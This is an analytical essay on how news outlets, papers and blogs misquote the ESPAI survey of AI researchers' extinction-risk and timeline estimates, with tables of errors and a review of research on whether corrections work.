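| Scientific American | April | A headline saying the survey exaggerates, above a correct report of the median |
| IFLScience | June | The 5% median as a "mean prediction" |
| Gizmodo | June | The researchers "conducted the study in December"; "some researchers" gave loss of control at least a 10% chance |
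| Techdirt | July | "Only 149" and "only 162" answers, under the heading "The Small Sample Size" |

An editor could easily fix the IFLScience and Gizmodo errors. The survey ran in October 2023, and Gizmodo's "some researchers" were 51% of those who answered. The BroBible article is harder to fix because it quotes Harris accurately, and editors rarely correct what a speaker said.

Techdirt's article says that AI Impacts asked only a small share of the respondents about extinction, which explains the small number of answers, but it still treats that number as a flaw. The article also says it is "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. That is now out of date, since the journal paper of October 2025 covers the 2022 answers too.

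This shows that a clarification on the survey team's own site isn't enough to get articles changed. It doesn't show that editors refuse to correct their stories, because there is no public sign that anyone asked these outlets to.

### Fourteen texts from 2025 and 2026

Checking fourteen recent texts against the seven errors and the 162-answers claim helps show how people quote the survey now. The texts were hand-picked, so they can show that an error survives but not how common it is. Seven cite the ESPAI, always the 2023 round. The others are a headline in *The Times* and six pieces prompted by the public argument about extinction in September 2026, where a reader might expect the survey to come up. The sample has no campaign material, although campaigners did a lot to spread "half of AI researchers".

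The best quotation of the survey results is in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Nate Soares and the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he had an obvious interest in the more alarming numbers. The paper nevertheless quotes the general variant exactly, with its median, mean and number of answers. Kestin and Soares also warn against a direct comparison with their own audience, partly because they had asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

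El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, keep the phrases "at least a 10% chance" and "as serious as human extinction". Their only fault is repeating the unexplained range from the preprint's abstract.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, avoid all seven errors but still misdescribe the survey. They give both dates for human-level AI and point out the 69 years between them. However, they say that full automation of labour (FAOL) requires "economic deployment", when the survey asked only whether it would be feasible. They also define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) correctly in the summary, as machines that outperform humans at every task, but incorrectly in a later chapter, as machines that can "carry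 out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The later definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, which used the same term.

The RAND report gives the right numbers, but its mistakes hide the main reason to distrust them, which is that the two dates are inconsistent. If HLMI were the easier milestone and FAOL also required companies to adopt the machines, a gap of 69 years would be unsurprising. Large language models did most of the drafting, with people checking, and the shared name probably explains the mix-up.

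Two small websites made errors that appear on the original list. JLW Newsletter (2026) quotes the wording of the extinction-or-disempowerment question and gives the right median and mean, but adds that "about half of all respondents estimated less than 5%". This is the reverse of omitting "at least", because it counts people who answered exactly 5% as having answered less. According to Grace's FAQ, the answer at the 45th percentile is still 5%, so at most 45% of respondents can have answered less than that.

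The other is Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), which shortens the result to a "5% median probability of human extinction". Its headline figure apparently comes from the University College London survey, which asked "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Someone can answer "misinformation" and still put extinction at 5%, so the few who named extinction aren't necessarily the only ones who worry about it.

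In her newsletter article *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) cites no percentages from the ESPAI. She quotes the survey paper only for its admission that experts forecast poorly, which is a fair use of it. But she then writes of a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants that "nothing since has matched its scale", although her article links to a survey of 2,778 people. She may have meant depth, since the 2022 participants deliberated for months.

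The seventh text is Vasco Grilo's January 2025 forum post, whose title takes only the earlier of the survey's two dates into account.

The most alarming of the fourteen headlines is "Experts predict AI will lead to the extinction of humanity", from a 2025 article by Leighton Woodhouse in *The Times*. The *Media* page of Katja Grace's website lists the article under pieces about AI in general, not under coverage of a survey round, so the headline may not be about the ESPAI at all. The survey wouldn't support it anyway, because predicting extinction means thinking it more likely than not, and in 2023 only one respondent in ten gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 25% chance.

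### The coverage of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The wide coverage was an opportunity for old misquotations of the surveys to resurface.

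Reporters mostly quoted individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives estimates from Hubinger, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and mentions no survey of researchers. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects warnings from nine experts. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites surveys of the public, including a mid-September poll in which 63% of 2,064 American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

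The phrase "half of AI researchers" seems to have disappeared from the coverage, but some of the same errors appeared in what replaced it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), a Semafor report, has extinction in its headline, but its summary has Paul Christiano warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Axios quotes Christiano as writing that in such a case "most people could die", which is not extinction either. Axios also lists Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" among the figures that echo Hubinger's, and Shendruk includes Amodei in a table of probabilities of human extinction. These reports repeat the fourth error, but with individuals instead of survey respondents.

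Some reports also changed the time limit. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036, but Shendruk reported it as "by 2030". Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, wrote "within the decade", which could mean by 2030 or by 2036, and the article's summary attributes the warning to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported the warning correctly, and the headline attributes it to one researcher and includes his figure and time limit.

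Hubinger's figure could also revive an old misquotation, because it happens to match the survey's best-known threshold. Readers who remember that about half of the surveyed researchers gave at least 10% may conclude that half of them agree with him, but the researchers were answering a broader question about a much longer period.

In the table, a dash means that the headline has no ESPAI figure, so there was nothing to check against the seven errors.

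| Text | Kind | What it reports | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo, January 2025 | Forum post | The merged timeline | 7, in the title |
| El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025 | Academic paper | 37.8% to 51.4% gave at least 10% | None of the seven; range unexplained |
| *The Times*, 2025 | News headline | Experts "predict" extinction | – |
| JLW Newsletter, January 2026 | Newsletter | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 2, in reverse |
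| Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | Policy report | 2047 and 2116 | None of the seven; both milestones misdefined |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, March 2026 | Academic paper | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, 1,321 answers | None |
| Intelligibberish, April 2026 | Blog | Median 5% | 4 |
| Shendruk, September 2026 | Newsletter | The caveat about forecasting | None of the seven; misjudges the survey's size |
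| McGreevy, September 2026 | News | One researcher's estimate | – |
| Chivers, September 2026 | News | Named researchers' warnings | – |
| Zeteo, September 2026 | News | Nine experts' warnings | – |
| Axios, September 2026 | News | Four people's estimates | – |
| Brown, September 2026 | News | Warnings from the industry | – |
| SmarterArticles, October 2026 | Blog | Polls of the public | – |

Three of the seven texts that cite the survey make one of the seven errors, and none repeats the 162-answers claim. Even if these texts were a random sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. One of the two texts published before the FAQ has an error, as do two of the five published after it. These numbers are far too small to show whether the FAQ had any effect.

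The sample also can't show an improvement since January 2024, because the texts that contained errors then were mostly quickly written news stories, whereas three of these seven are research papers or reports whose authors had much longer to check their work.

### Who saw the error and who saw the correction

Grace's website lists nine articles about the 2023 round. Five of them, in Business Insider, *New Scientist*, Semafor, Gizmodo and *Nature Briefing*, have headlines that give a 5% chance or risk and leave out disempowerment. The *Nature Briefing* headline, "There's a 5% risk that AI will wipe out humanity", doesn't attribute the estimate to anyone. The list is far from complete, as FOX 9, IFLScience and others also covered the survey. According to the website, the tracking service Altmetric recorded 137 news stories about the 2016 round.

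The corrections had a much smaller visible audience than the results. In January 2026, the FAQ and the post recommending Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis had 6 likes each on the AI Impacts blog. The January 2024 summary of the results, the blog's most popular post, had 40.

Likes give only a rough guess at readership. One of Coxon's resignation posts had 24.1 million views and 119,000 likes when Zeteo reproduced it, or about 200 views per like. At that rate, the FAQ's 6 likes would mean about 1,200 readers. Blog readers may behave very differently from people on X, but even with ten times as many readers per like, the FAQ would have reached only 12,000. The five headlines together probably reached more people, but no audience figures are available for the news articles, so the size of the gap is unknown.

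Timing made this worse. The news stories came out on or soon after 4 January 2024, and the FAQ followed almost 22 months later, when few of the stories' readers were probably still thinking about the survey.

A correction doesn't need to reach everyone who saw the error. Reaching one person who is about to write a paper or a news story matters more than reaching many who have already forgotten the headline. According to Grace's website, she or her work has appeared in the media over a hundred times, including on *NBC Nightly News*, so a correction in her next interview could easily reach more people than the FAQ has.

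### What research on corrections has found

Corrections change beliefs when people read them. In 2021 the political scientists Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood published experiments they had run simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They tested 22 fact-checks by showing some people a false claim and others the claim with its correction. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects lasted more than two weeks. Seeing a false claim alone raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points.

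Changing what people cite is much harder. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider, also in 2021, studied citations of 7,813 retracted biomedical papers. Retraction is the strongest correction a journal can make, yet only 722 of the 13,252 passages that cited these papers after they were retracted (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

An example closer to the ESPAI is a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received opioids. In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues counted 608 later citations of the letter. About 72% of them used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. Here too, people repeated a real finding without its limits, and they did so for decades in journals whose authors are supposed to check their references.

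Kestin and Soares also provide some recent evidence on opinions about AI risk itself. They surveyed their Harvard audience before and after an hour of talk, discussion and questions, and matched the answers of 89 people. The average estimate of the risk rose by 6 points, but the change depended heavily on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 75% didn't change theirs. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

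The event was an argument for a position rather than a correction, and the study had no comparison group. But most people who quote the ESPAI in talks and essays have heard a great deal about AI risk. If their opinions about the survey are as settled as the event audience's opinions about the risk, a correction will affect their readers more than it affects them.

### Why a disputed statistic may be different

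Porter and Wood showed their participants the correction, whereas an advocate has to come across the FAQ or look for it. Their participants also only had to rate how true a claim was, and had no reason to keep repeating it. Someone who gives the same talk every week can accept that the figure applies only to people who replied, and still say "half of AI researchers" because it is shorter and works better on stage.

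Many fact-checks are also easier because the claim is simply false. "Half of AI researchers" gets the share roughly right but the group wrong. Telling people the phrase is misleading may make them overcorrect, as happened with the 162-answers claim, which Techdirt was still publishing three years later.

Grace knows the survey best, but she also has a stake in its reputation, and critics already suspect her funders of having an agenda, so her corrections may carry little weight with them. A critic who told fellow critics that the 4% figure is wrong would probably be more persuasive, as would a campaigner who told other campaigners to add "who replied". Soares's paper sets a similar example, though it doesn't correct anyone.

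### Other explanations for better quotation

The accurate quotations in the sample are probably due more to better reports than to corrections. The numbers in Kestin and Soares's paper match the preprint's table of question variants. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane followed a sentence in the abstract that already included "at least". Sarma and colleagues reported both dates, as the journal abstract does. All three teams cite the survey paper for their figures, so the FAQ may have played no part.

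Another possible explanation is that some writers were better informed. Soares runs a research institute that works on the same risks as AI Impacts and is in the same city, so he can be expected to know how the survey works. Differences in knowledge would also explain why the errors in the sample are mostly on small websites and in a forum post. But Sarma and colleagues know the field and cite the survey in detail, and they still confuse its definitions.

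Lower interest in the survey is the most likely reason the old misquotations were missing from the September 2026 headlines. By then the 2023 answers were nearly three years old, and reporters could quote named insiders who gave bigger numbers. Debate has also shifted to other polls, such as the one on slowing AI development that Sandle reported in November. If the misquotations disappeared only because reporters stopped quoting the survey, they haven't been corrected and could return with the next round.

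### A study that could settle it

A better test would use the same search to find every text citing the ESPAI in fixed periods before and after 31 October 2025, then draw a random sample from each period. Two people would check the sampled texts for errors without knowing their dates. They would need about 80 texts from each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 40% to 20%. They would also need to count errors separately for news stories, research papers and campaign material, because a change in the mix of texts could look like an improvement.

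Even a clear fall in misreadings wouldn't show that the FAQ had caused it. The authors could also track misreadings of a survey whose team never published corrections, such as the 2022 survey of language researchers. If misreadings of both surveys became rarer, the cause would probably be something other than the FAQ.

The survey team could also run a cheap experiment. After the next round of coverage, it could list every article with a plain factual error and toss a coin to decide when to contact each article's editors. It would email the editors of about half the articles at once, with a short note giving the wrong sentence and a replacement, and send the rest the same email a month later. If editors had corrected many more articles in the first group by the end of that month, the emails would be the reason.
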